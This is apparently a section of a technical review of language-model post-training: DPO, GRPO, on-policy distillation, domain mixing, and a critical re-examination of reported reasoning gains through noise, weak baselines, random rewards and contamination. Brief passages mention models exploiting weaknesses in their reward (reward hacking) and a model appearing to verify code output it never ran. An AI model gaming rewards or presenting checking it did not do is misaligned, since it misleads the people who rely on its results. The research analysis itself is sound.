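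**Preference training.** The team then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same question, making the better response more probable relative to the worse one. The better response always came from Qwen3-32B and the worse one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size, so nobody had to judge individual pairs.

In a test on a 7B version that scored 58.8% on AIME 2025, SFT on the Qwen3-32B responses alone lowered the score to 52.8%, while DPO on the same responses paired with much worse ones raised it to 66.3%. The team thinks that the 32B responses were no better than what the model had already learned to imitate, but that it could still learn from the contrast with the worse ones. DPO also increased the chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 attempts, so it did more than make the model more reliable on problems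 it could already solve.

**Reinforcement learning.** The RL data contains about 105,000 questions, with 30,000 each in mathematics and instruction following and slightly fewer in code and chat. Programs check the mathematics, instruction-following and code responses, and Qwen3-32B grades the chat responses from 0 to 1. The algorithm is GRPO with most of the fixes from DAPO and Dr. GRPO. To correct for rounding differences between the generation and update programs, it also weights each token by the ratio of the probabilities the two programs assign to it, up to a cap.

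The first 750 RL steps added less than 2 points on AIME 2025. Continuing the run to 2,300 steps added another 5.6 points, and the score had not plateaued when the team ran out of computing time. A developer who stopped at 750 steps could easily have concluded that RL adds little after good SFT.

The largest gains were in following instructions. The RL questions use the same types of constraint as IFEval, so the higher score on that test is weak evidence that the model follows new kinds of instructions better. IFBench is better evidence because it tests constraints that were left out of training, and the score there almost doubled. The chat score fell back to where it had been after SFT. The changes on GPQA are too small to interpret, since repeated runs of that test typically differ by about 1.5 points.

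Generating responses took far more computing power than learning from them. The 32B run used 20 machines to write responses and 8 to update the model, and those 8 spent three quarters of their time waiting. Responses averaged about 14,600 tokens but could reach 32,000. Waiting for the longest response in each batch would have wasted more than half of the machines' capacity. The team instead started a new response whenever one finished, and replaced the model's parameters without stopping responses in progress. These and other engineering changes more than tripled the speed.

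Training the first version took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining and midtraining took 47 of those days. The longer RL run took another 21 days on 224 chips, or about $226,000 at the same price. The final model beat Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, 78.1% to 70.9%, but scored lower on GPQA and LiveCodeBench.

### On-policy distillation

The 7B version of Olmo 3 did less well against Qwen3-8B, especially on tests of knowledge. The Olmo team says this is mainly because Qwen trained its small models by distilling them from its largest one. The last part of that training was on-policy distillation.

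The student first writes a response y of T tokens to a question x. The teacher writes nothing. It only reads the response and calculates the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens. The loss is

L = (1/T) Σₜ [log π_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)].

Suppose that the student is working out 17 × 24, has written "17 × 4", and continues with three tokens.

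| Student's token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Difference of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.01 | +3.91 |
| wait | 0.10 | 0.40 | −1.39 |

The loss is (0 + 3.91 − 1.39)/3 = 0.84. Training leaves the probability of "is" unchanged, makes the wrong product much less likely, and makes "wait" more likely after that product. GRPO would have given all three tokens the same advantage, based on whether the final answer was 408. On-policy distillation doesn't require the correct answer.

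Averaged over many responses, this loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between student and teacher. Developers can minimise it with their existing RL code. Tencent's Yuanbao team, in *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), replaced GRPO's advantage with the negative of each token's difference, so the three tokens above would get advantages of 0, −3.91 and +1.39. LMSYS (2026) describes a version in its training software that compares several candidate tokens at each position instead of only the one the student wrote. This gives the student more information per response.

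A student model trained to copy a teacher's solutions sees few of the mistakes it is likely to make itself. A good teacher would almost never write that 17 × 4 is 64, so its solutions would rarely show what to do after that mistake. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this problem exposure bias. In on-policy distillation, the student gets feedback on its own mistakes, and the feedback changes as those mistakes change.

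The Qwen team compared on-policy distillation with RL on Qwen3-8B. Both runs started from a version already trained on teacher-written text, which scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. RL raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800, not counting the computation used to train the teacher.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, obtained a similar result and also compared the method with SFT. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the figures from the company's *On-Policy Distillation*, which builds on Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on 400,000 questions brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024, and on-policy distillation from that point reached 70% in about 150 steps. The company estimated that SFT would have needed about 2 million questions to reach 70%, and therefore 9 to 30 times as much compute as on-policy distillation,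 depending on whether the SFT data already exists. Nobody ran SFT on 2 million questions, and the estimate extends a trend from smaller datasets, so this comparison is less reliable than the one with RL.

On-policy distillation can also fail. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for success: the student and teacher must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have capabilities that the student has not already encountered in training. A teacher can score higher on tests without meeting the second condition. The paper reports that a 7B model from the same family as a 1.5B student can be no different, as a teacher, from another 1.5B model.

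In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a 0.6B student learning logic puzzles from an 8B teacher improved at first, then lost its gains midway through training and never fully caught up with the teacher. A modified method avoided this collapse. On AIME 2024, it also raised a 1.7B model's score from 10% to over 41% in 150 updates, by which point GRPO had reached only about 25%.

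Small models have continued to improve quickly. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on models that also read images, credits the same kind of distillation for the performance of its small versions. It lists AIME 2025 scores of 65.6% for the original Qwen3-4B and 81.3% for an updated version of the same size. The updated version's score is slightly higher than that of Olmo 3.1, which has eight times as many parameters, though the two teams ran the test separately.

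### How developers combine domains

To make a model good at mathematics, code and conversation, some developers train it on all three domains at once, some train it on one domain after another, and others train a separate copy on each.

The Olmo team first ran RL on each domain separately to find useful datasets, then trained on all domains together, mixing the best datasets in roughly equal amounts. The mixed run earned lower rewards during training than the single-domain runs in their own domains, but it did as well or better on the tests. The team suspects that a model trained on a single domain learns to exploit weaknesses in that domain's reward, and that variety makes this harder.

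Rufus-Air is trained in stages ordered by how reliable the reward is. Stages with checkable answers come first, and stages where a model judges the responses come later. This order leaves less time for reward hacking, as does DeepSeek's late use of preference rewards in R1.

Training a model in stages can erase what it learned earlier. *CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, 2026) tried to prevent this by recording the main directions in which each stage changes the parameters. If part of a later update would move the parameters back along one of these directions, the method shrinks that part to a fifth of its size. It enlarges by 20% any part that points the same way as before, and leaves the rest alone. An update of −0.5 along an old direction would become −0.1, and one of +0.5 would become +0.6.

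Zhang and colleagues trained on instructions, then chat, then mathematics, with 8,000 questions for each. Their chat stage, which depends on a learned judge, came before mathematics, the opposite of the order in Rufus-Air. The method averaged 47.9% with Qwen2.5-7B and 50.7% with Qwen3-4B, each about one point better than the strongest alternative. That is a small gain for a more complicated procedure, and the protection against forgetting may account for only part of it, because Zhang and colleagues also used a new judge for the chat responses.

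Training separate specialists has become common in the newest recipes. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (October 2026) begins with SFT on 5.27 million examples, about half of them without a chain of thought so that the model can also answer directly. The developers then use RL to train three copies as specialists, one on about 16,000 code questions, one on 16,200 instruction questions and one on 35,500 mathematics questions. With 16 responses to each question and several passes through the data, RL uses about 2.6 million responses, half as many as for R1-Zero. Finally, the developers merge the specialists into one model through on-policy distillation.

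During merging, a single student answers questions from every domain, and the specialist for each question's domain scores the response. Every score is a comparison of token probabilities, so the developer does not have to balance a reward for passing program tests against a judge's rating of an essay. The specialists also share a starting point with the student, which makes them more likely to reason in compatible ways.

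Measured gains from this approach are moderate so far. *MMVistaReason* (2026), a recipe for models that read images, reports averages after SFT of 70.8% for a 4B model and 72.3% for a 9B model. Training specialists with RL and merging them raised these to 72.8% and 74.4%. The gains from RL and merging aren't reported separately, so we can't tell whether one mixed RL run would have done as well. A month later, *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) reused some of MMVistaReason's published data in another recipe with one teacher per domain, and extended the approach to video.

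RL on web search alone made a Tencent model better at searching but worse at mathematics, science and logic. To repair this damage, Tencent's team trained four specialist teacher models, one each for mathematics, code, logic and science. It then continued the search training while these teachers scored the model's responses to general questions. When further training weakened another model's ability to follow instructions, Thinking Machines Lab used an even simpler teacher to restore it, an earlier version of the same model.

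Large developers have also adopted on-policy distillation. According to Tencent's team, the developers of DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Qwen3 all used some form of it. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 with both cascade RL, in which the model trains on one domain after another, and multi-domain on-policy distillation.

### How far open models are behind

Anyone can download the weights of all the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models in the table, but the best models of late 2026 are available only through their developers' services. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index combining many tests.

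On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. By the same measure, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, the same as the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1.

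The gap depends on the day you measure it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Epoch AI averaged over several months on its own index and found a lag of about four months since January 2026. Both measures compare the strongest models of any size, so a model that fits on a single computer is further behind. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

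## How much of the reported progress survives careful measurement?

Independent measurements confirm many of the largest reported gains, but many of the smaller ones shrink or vanish. Some were within the random variation in scores on a thirty-question test, and others came from measuring the starting model badly. Results on Qwen2.5 models, which most replications used, need particular care because some of the test problems were probably in their pretraining data, and their scores can rise even when they are trained with random rewards.

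### The noise in a thirty-question test

AIME has thirty questions a year. If a model answers each question once and gets half of them right, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091,

or about 9 points. This is the typical distance between the measured score and the model's accuracy on questions of this kind in general.

Developers reduce the error by sampling many responses to each question. If pᵢ is the model's chance of solving question i, and the developer averages K responses to each of n questions, the square of the standard error is

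(1/n) [ mean(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/K + var(pᵢ) ].

Sampling more responses per question reduces the error from variation between responses, but not the error from the choice of questions. Suppose a model solves fifteen of the thirty questions 90% of the time and the other fifteen 10% of the time. The standard error of its score is 9.1 points with one response per question and still 7.3 points with 64. When two models answer the same questions, part of the error from the choice of questions cancels out of the difference between their scores, because a hard question tends to be hard for both.

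Averaging also does not reduce differences between training runs. A developer can measure those only by retraining the model with a different random seed (the number that initializes the random number generator).

### Running the tests again

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and varied one condition at a time. Changing only the sampling seed moved a model's score by 5 to 15 points, with the largest swings on AIME 2024 and another small test. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on five computing clusters produced differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024, even after averaging over several seeds. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and one different token early in a long chain of thought can change everything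 after it.

Models tuned to follow instructions did worse without their chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply, though some base models do better without one. A low limit on response length also lowered scores.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested published models under one set of conditions, with ten runs per model on AIME and each model's best sampling settings. The table compares the scores they measured before and after RL with those the developers published.

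| Model after RL | Starting model | AIME 2024, published (%) | AIME 2024, tested again (%) | AIME 2025, tested again (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | 29 → 43.1 | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
| Open-RS1 | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | – | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8.6 → 24.0 | 20.7 → 22.7 | 8.7 → 10.7 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | – | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 |
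| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | – | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.3 → 15.6 | 3.3 → 14.0 | 0.0 → 4.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | – → 17.9 | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 |

Open-RS's developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but almost none of that improvement remained under careful measurement. DeepScaleR kept a solid gain on both AIME exams, though a smaller one than its developers had published. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored slightly higher than Hu and colleagues had reported, and it beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned 7B model on both AIME exams.

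Hochlehnert and colleagues also argue that the RL models built on DeepSeek's 1.5B model do not significantly outperform it, because their improvements fall within the range of that model's individual runs. This test is too strict, since an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points on the thirty questions of AIME 2024 is about three times the standard error.

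The gains from training on another model's solutions held up better than most of the gains from RL. OpenThinker2, trained on a million of R1's solutions, scored 53.0% on AIME 2024 and 41.0% on AIME 2025, against 12.3% and 7.3% for the instruction-tuned Qwen model it started from. But this method still depends on a teacher that learned through RL.

### Baselines that were too low

The SimpleRL-Zoo result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B shows how a low baseline can inflate a gain. Zeng and colleagues reported that training raised the model's AIME score from 8.6% to 24.0%, a gain of about 15 points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the test, the score rose from 20.7% to 22.7%, a gain of 2 points. The difference comes mainly from the starting model's score, since the two groups' scores for the trained model are close. On MATH-500, the repeated test found a real gain, from 64.3% to 76.9%.

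Base models are easy to underestimate because they only continue text. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, gives the example of a model that writes a wrong answer and then explains why it is wrong, as a textbook might. A program that checks only the first answer counts this as a reasoning failure. After a little RL, the model gives one answer in the expected place, so its score rises even if its reasoning has not improved.

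Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on RL for language models and found that most reported much lower baseline scores than Qwen's developers or Hochlehnert and colleagues did. Prabhu co-wrote both critiques. In several cases, the model scored lower after RL than the starting model did when measured properly. A better prompt, suitable sampling settings or a few worked examples would have raised scores as much as RL did, without training.

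One of the seven papers reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500, whereas three other groups had measured about 64%. A reader of *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that a better test procedure might also add 15 points to the trained model's score. Only testing both models under the same conditions could settle this. The critics agreed but replied that, as far as they knew, the trained models were not available. Their evidence therefore shows that the size of many gains is unknown, not that the gains are false.

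### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, the paper with the 49.4% baseline, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the reward for correct answers with worse and worse substitutes. One rewarded any response with an answer in a box. Another rewarded only responses that matched a known wrong answer. The last gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random.

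| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Known wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Random rewards do not favour correct answers, even when most of the rewarded responses are correct. GRPO compares each response's reward with those of the rest of its group, so in that case most of the penalised responses are correct too.

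The low baseline probably explains part of the gain. With a baseline of 64.3% instead of 49.4%, the gain on MATH-500 would be about 6 points with random rewards and 14 with correct ones, assuming the trained scores are accurate. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same team, reported that a meaningless prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as training with random rewards had.

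Other model families mostly did not improve. OLMo2-7B gained substantially only from correct rewards, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only from rewards that carried some information about the right answer. Many methods that seemed to need little or no supervision had been tested mainly on Qwen models. When Shao and colleagues tried two of these methods on other families, the gains often disappeared.

### Habits, clipping or memory?

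Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before this training, already wrote Python code in 65% of its responses to MATH-500, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for those without it. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to over 95%. Instructing the model to start with Python, without the training, raised its score by 15 points, but the same instruction lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by almost 22 points.

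The researchers tested whether this habit caused the gains by withholding the reward from any response that contained Python. Rewarding boxed answers then stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers still helped as much as before on MATH-500, so the habit cannot explain all of the gains.

GRPO's upper clipping limit holds back rare tokens but not very common ones, as the DAPO team had noted. Random rewards push token probabilities up and down equally, but this difference can make them slightly favor whatever the model already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, although some runs improved by chance.

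Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculated an upper bound on the clipping effect and argue that the effect is too small to teach the model anything. In their view, clipping makes responses less varied, but this alone does not make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They propose that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model, and are more likely to improve it, because it writes fewer wrong responses for them to reinforce. Shao and colleagues still give the clipping explanation in a February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*.

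Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for contamination by giving models only the first 60% of each question and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 questions word for word and gave the correct answer to 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. One example began "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", and Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of the question, a full solution and the correct answer, 7.

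| Share of questions completed exactly from the first 60% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen's scores of zero on newer tests make it very unlikely that it was just good at predicting how questions end. They also suggest a second reason why LIMR and Oat-Zero improved by 10 and 7 points on AIME 2024 but not at all on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues attributed this pattern to overfitting during RL, but the base model may already have memorized some of the older problems.

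Wu and colleagues next trained the same Qwen model on arithmetic problems that a program had just generated. The answers had many decimal places, so the model would almost never have earned a reward for an exact match. They instead rewarded an answer a according to its distance from the correct answer b:

r = 1 − 0.5 min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 min(|a − b|/(|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 408, an answer of 408.5 earns about 0.75. With this reward the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of sixteen attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding bad answers ruined performance.

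Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memory retrieval inside the model. After training with spurious rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned higher probability to the answers to MATH-500 questions but lower probability to the text as a whole, while Llama assigned lower probability to both. The researchers traced the retrieval to layers 18–20 by copying internal signals from the trained model into the base model. Strengthening or weakening particular neurons there raised or lowered the score on contaminated questions. However, they treated every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of what they wanted to show.

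The strongest evidence that contamination is not the only cause of gains from random rewards comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They applied RL to OLMo-2 7B checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and tested the model on newly generated word problems. At the end of ordinary pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards added 4.3. After 5 billion tokens of midtraining, the model started at 13.5% and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points, with four of the eight runs reaching between 59% and 77.5%.

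Mao and colleagues also trained both versions on the same responses with the same random rewards. The midtrained version gained 13.7 points on average from one set of responses, while the earlier version gained 2.9. The number of wrong responses rewarded by chance was identical, so Chen and colleagues' explanation cannot account for the difference. But across twelve versions from midtraining, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three. This variation may be why Shao and colleagues saw no such gain in OLMo2-7B.

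These explanations are compatible. Random rewards can make a model settle on something it already does fairly often, which may be recalling an answer, writing code or working through a problem in the requested format. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes from simplified experiments that RL works when the base model is already likely enough to produce the desired behaviour. But on new problems, correct rewards produced larger and much more reliable gains than random rewards in both Qwen and OLMo.

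### What remains of the "aha moment"

DeepSeek's evidence for the "aha moment" was the growing use of words such as "wait" during training. This evidence was already weak because the base model wrote such phrases before any RL. The experiments with random rewards weaken it further, because Qwen used Python much more often as training went on even though the rewards contained no information about whether Python helped. An increase in a behavior during training therefore does not show that the model learned it was useful.

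The Python responses also give a reason not to take visible checking literally. In one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a short program followed by its "output", 10.816653826391969. The number was correct, but the model had predicted it as text without running the program. When a model appears to verify its work in a sentence, it may likewise not have done any actual verification.

Longer responses don't reliably indicate better reasoning. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that long responses were more often wrong, especially above 10,000 tokens, even when the model finished them. This is probably in large part because harder problems lead to both longer responses and more errors.

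### Newer problems and other models

R1 itself scored well on an exam held after DeepSeek published its weights, so contamination cannot explain the result. Guo and colleagues report that it averaged 11.3 out of 15, or about 75%, on AIME 2025, which took place in February 2025. R1 had scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, and a different set of questions could easily account for the drop of about 5 points.

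DeepSeek's small distilled models also scored close to their reported results when retested. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the 7B model at 52.3% on AIME 2024, where DeepSeek had reported 55.5%, and at 39.0% on AIME 2025. Among the RL replications, Open-Reasoner-Zero's rise from 0 to 15.7% on AIME 2025 is hard to attribute to memorization, because Qwen2.5-7B could not complete any of those questions when given the first 60% of each.

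Results in other model families also support the basic method. Zeng and colleagues improved Llama and Mistral models with correct rewards, and the OLMo experiments found similar improvements on newly generated problems. The gains on AIME were often small, but random rewards mostly fail in these families, so the models more likely learned from the correct answers.

### Checking a claimed replication

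A reader can judge most claims of this kind by looking for the following information.

- How many questions does the test have, and how many responses per question did the developers average? Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on a test as small as AIME.
- Did the developers test the starting model themselves, with a prompt that suits it and the same length limit and answer checker as for the trained model? If other groups report a higher baseline, the gain should be recalculated from theirs.
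- Did the test questions appear after the starting model's training data was collected? AIME 2025 is a clean test for R1 but may not be for a model trained in 2026.
- How much does the same training achieve with random rewards, or with rewards for format alone? Only the gain beyond that is evidence that the model learned from correct answers.
- Does the method work on a model from outside the Qwen family?
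- How many times did the developers repeat the training, and do they report the average or the best run? Half of the eight OLMo runs with random rewards would have looked like a breakthrough on their own.
- Have the developers published the trained model and its individual responses, so that someone else can repeat the test?

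## Does training on mathematics alone improve other subjects?

Training on mathematics alone often raises a model's scores in other subjects, but some of the increase comes from learning to give answers in the format a test expects, which a better prompt might also have achieved. In comparisons that reduce this effect, mathematics training still helps with logic puzzles and hard science questions, mainly when it teaches the model to reason at length. It has brought little or no reliable improvement on medical, legal and financial questions.

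### A survey of published models

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and concluded that most that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other domains. The study's first version (2025) gives the individual scores.

The team sorted twelve tests into three groups. The mathematics group contains AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. The "other reasoning" group contains GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench, ACPBench (planning problems) and HeadQA (exam questions for healthcare specialists). The "non-reasoning" group contains IFEval, CoQA (a conversation about a passage of text), MC-TACO (common sense about time, such as how long an event lasts) and HaluEval (spotting made-up information).

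In the main comparison, all nine models trained with SFT scored lower on the non-reasoning tests than they had before that training, while five of the six trained with RL scored higher. But seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, which had more to lose, and all six RL models started from base models. For example, OpenThinker3-7B fell from 80.0% to 41.4% on IFEval, while SimpleRL-Zoo's 7B model rose from 47.4% to 48.4%, so they ended seven points apart. Several of the SFT models were also trained on code and science, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on mathematics.

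### One base model, one subject

For a cleaner test, the team trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems and nothing else. The RL run used GRPO with 16 responses per problem and took 140 steps of 512 problems, or about one and a half passes through the set. The SFT runs made the same number of passes over correct solutions by Qwen3-32B, one version with thinking traces and one without.

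The last column gives the scores of Qwen's own chat version of the same model, with its thinking mode switched off. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Base model | RL | SFT with thinking traces | SFT without them | Qwen's chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 27.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 21.3 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 82.2 |
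| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 36.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 50.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 51.8 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 64.3 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 36.3 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 44.1 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.9 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 90.5 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 70.7 |

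RL on mathematics raised the score on every test, though only negligibly on IFEval. SFT with thinking traces achieved nearly the same results as RL on AIME and GPQA Diamond, but it made the model worse at programming and much worse on all four non-reasoning tests.

In one of the team's examples of such a loss, the prompt asks for a resignation email and tells the model to repeat the request first, with nothing before it. The RL model did this and wrote the email. The SFT model opened with "Okay, so I need to write an email", went over the instructions for more than 3,000 tokens, and never produced a finished email.

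Some of the loss may not be lost ability. In the same evaluation, Qwen's chat version scored 90.5% on IFEval with thinking off and 42.9% with thinking on, and its HaluEval score dropped from 70.7% to under 6%. Both modes use the same parameters, so the long thinking traces must have spoiled many answers or kept the grading program from finding them. The traces can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model trained without them did just as badly on IFEval and HaluEval.

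The team also measured how far training had moved each model from its base by checking how highly the base model ranked each token the trained model wrote. On average, the RL model's tokens ranked about one place below the base model's first choice, while those of the SFT model without thinking traces ranked more than ten places below. In the solution to one algebra puzzle, 15 tokens from an RL model and 390 from an SFT model differed from the base model's first choice. Some of that gap arose because the SFT solution was several times longer.

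In the 2026 version, Huan and colleagues identify on-policy training as the main cause of transfer. A model that learns from its own responses keeps more of its general abilities, whether it is trained with RL or supervised learning. The original experiment alone could not establish this, partly because the SFT runs used fifty times the learning rate of the RL run. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) also argue that transfer from SFT is "not absent but conditional".

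### Recalculating the Transferability Index

The 2025 version summarises transfer in one number, the Transferability Index. It starts with the average relative gain in each group g of tests,

ΔR_g = (1/n_g) Σ_b (S_b,trained − S_b,base) / S_b,base,

where n_g is the number of tests in the group and S_b is a model's score on test b. It then divides this by the relative gain in mathematics:

TI_g = 100 × ΔR_g / ΔR_math.

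If the model has improved at mathematics, an index of 100 means its scores in the other group rose by the same proportion, and a negative index means they fell.

The RL model's relative gains on the four mathematics tests are 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, averaging 1.76. Its relative gains on GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench, ACPBench and HeadQA are 0.35, 0.37, 5.11 and 0.07, averaging 1.48. The index for other reasoning is therefore 100 × 1.48/1.76 = 84, but the 2025 version reports 79.6.

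| Transferability Index | RL | SFT with thinking traces |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasoning, as printed | 79.6 | 68.6 |
| Other reasoning, recalculated | 84 | 86 |
| Other reasoning without ACPBench | 15 | −0.5 |
| Non-reasoning, recalculated | 29 | −41 |
| Non-reasoning without CoQA | 5 | −37 |

By the stated formula, RL has no advantage over SFT in other reasoning. The RL model does have the higher average score in that group, 51.0% against 45.3%, mostly because it is better at programming. (The 2025 version prints an average of 60.0% for it, but the four scores give 51.0%.)

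Nearly all of the index comes from ACPBench, where the base model scored only 10.7%. Relative gains exaggerate improvements from a very low starting score, and dividing by the gain in mathematics exaggerates them further when that gain is small. The SFT model without thinking traces improved little at mathematics, and its index for other reasoning works out to about 740, even though it got worse at programming and HeadQA. The index can't be calculated if the base model scores zero on a benchmark, as Llama-3.1-8B did on AIME.

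The difference between the RL and SFT models is more robust on non-reasoning tests. Removing CoQA lowers the RL model's index from 29 to 5, but the SFT model's index stays strongly negative. RL on mathematics roughly preserved Qwen3-14B-Base's abilities on these tests, while SFT on another model's solutions greatly lowered its scores.

### Skill or answer format?

A score of 10.7% on ACPBench is too low to measure planning ability, because the team used only the multiple-choice questions, and random guessing among four options would score 25%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.3% on the same test and 2.4% on GPQA Diamond, which also offers four options. The grading program most likely could not find an answer in much of what these base models wrote.

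RL on any subject can fix this, as it does for base models in mathematics, by teaching the model to give one clear answer in the place the grading program checks. SFT on complete solutions can teach the same habit. All three mathematics-trained versions of Qwen3-14B-Base scored between 65% and 69% on ACPBench, close to the chat version's 64.3%, although they differed widely in mathematics and programming. One would expect such similar scores if the base model already had the ability and training only taught it to give answers the program could grade.

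*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a larger model. RL on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-32B from 79.7% to 92.2% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 54.8% to 63.9% on LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning. The instruction-tuned version scored 93.3% and 65.4%. On HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, RL raised the score from 79.8% to 91.4% and cut the average response from 494 tokens to 201, probably because the model had learned to stop once it had answered. Instruction tuning also teaches some real skills, so the similar scores do not prove that the gains came only from format.

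*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence by comparing 18 published RL models with the models they started from. One of the RL models, OREAL-7B, was trained with RL on mathematics only and became slightly worse at mathematics. Yet its score on MBPP, another test of short Python programs, rose from 20.4% to 80.9%. Since its mathematics did not improve, this gain can hardly be the result of better mathematics carrying over to programming.

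Format can also make a model look as if it has lost a skill. After RL, the larger OREAL-32B's score on MBPP barely changed, from 71.8% to 72.4%, but its score on HumanEval fell from 65.2% to 10.4%. A loss of basic programming ability should have lowered both scores.

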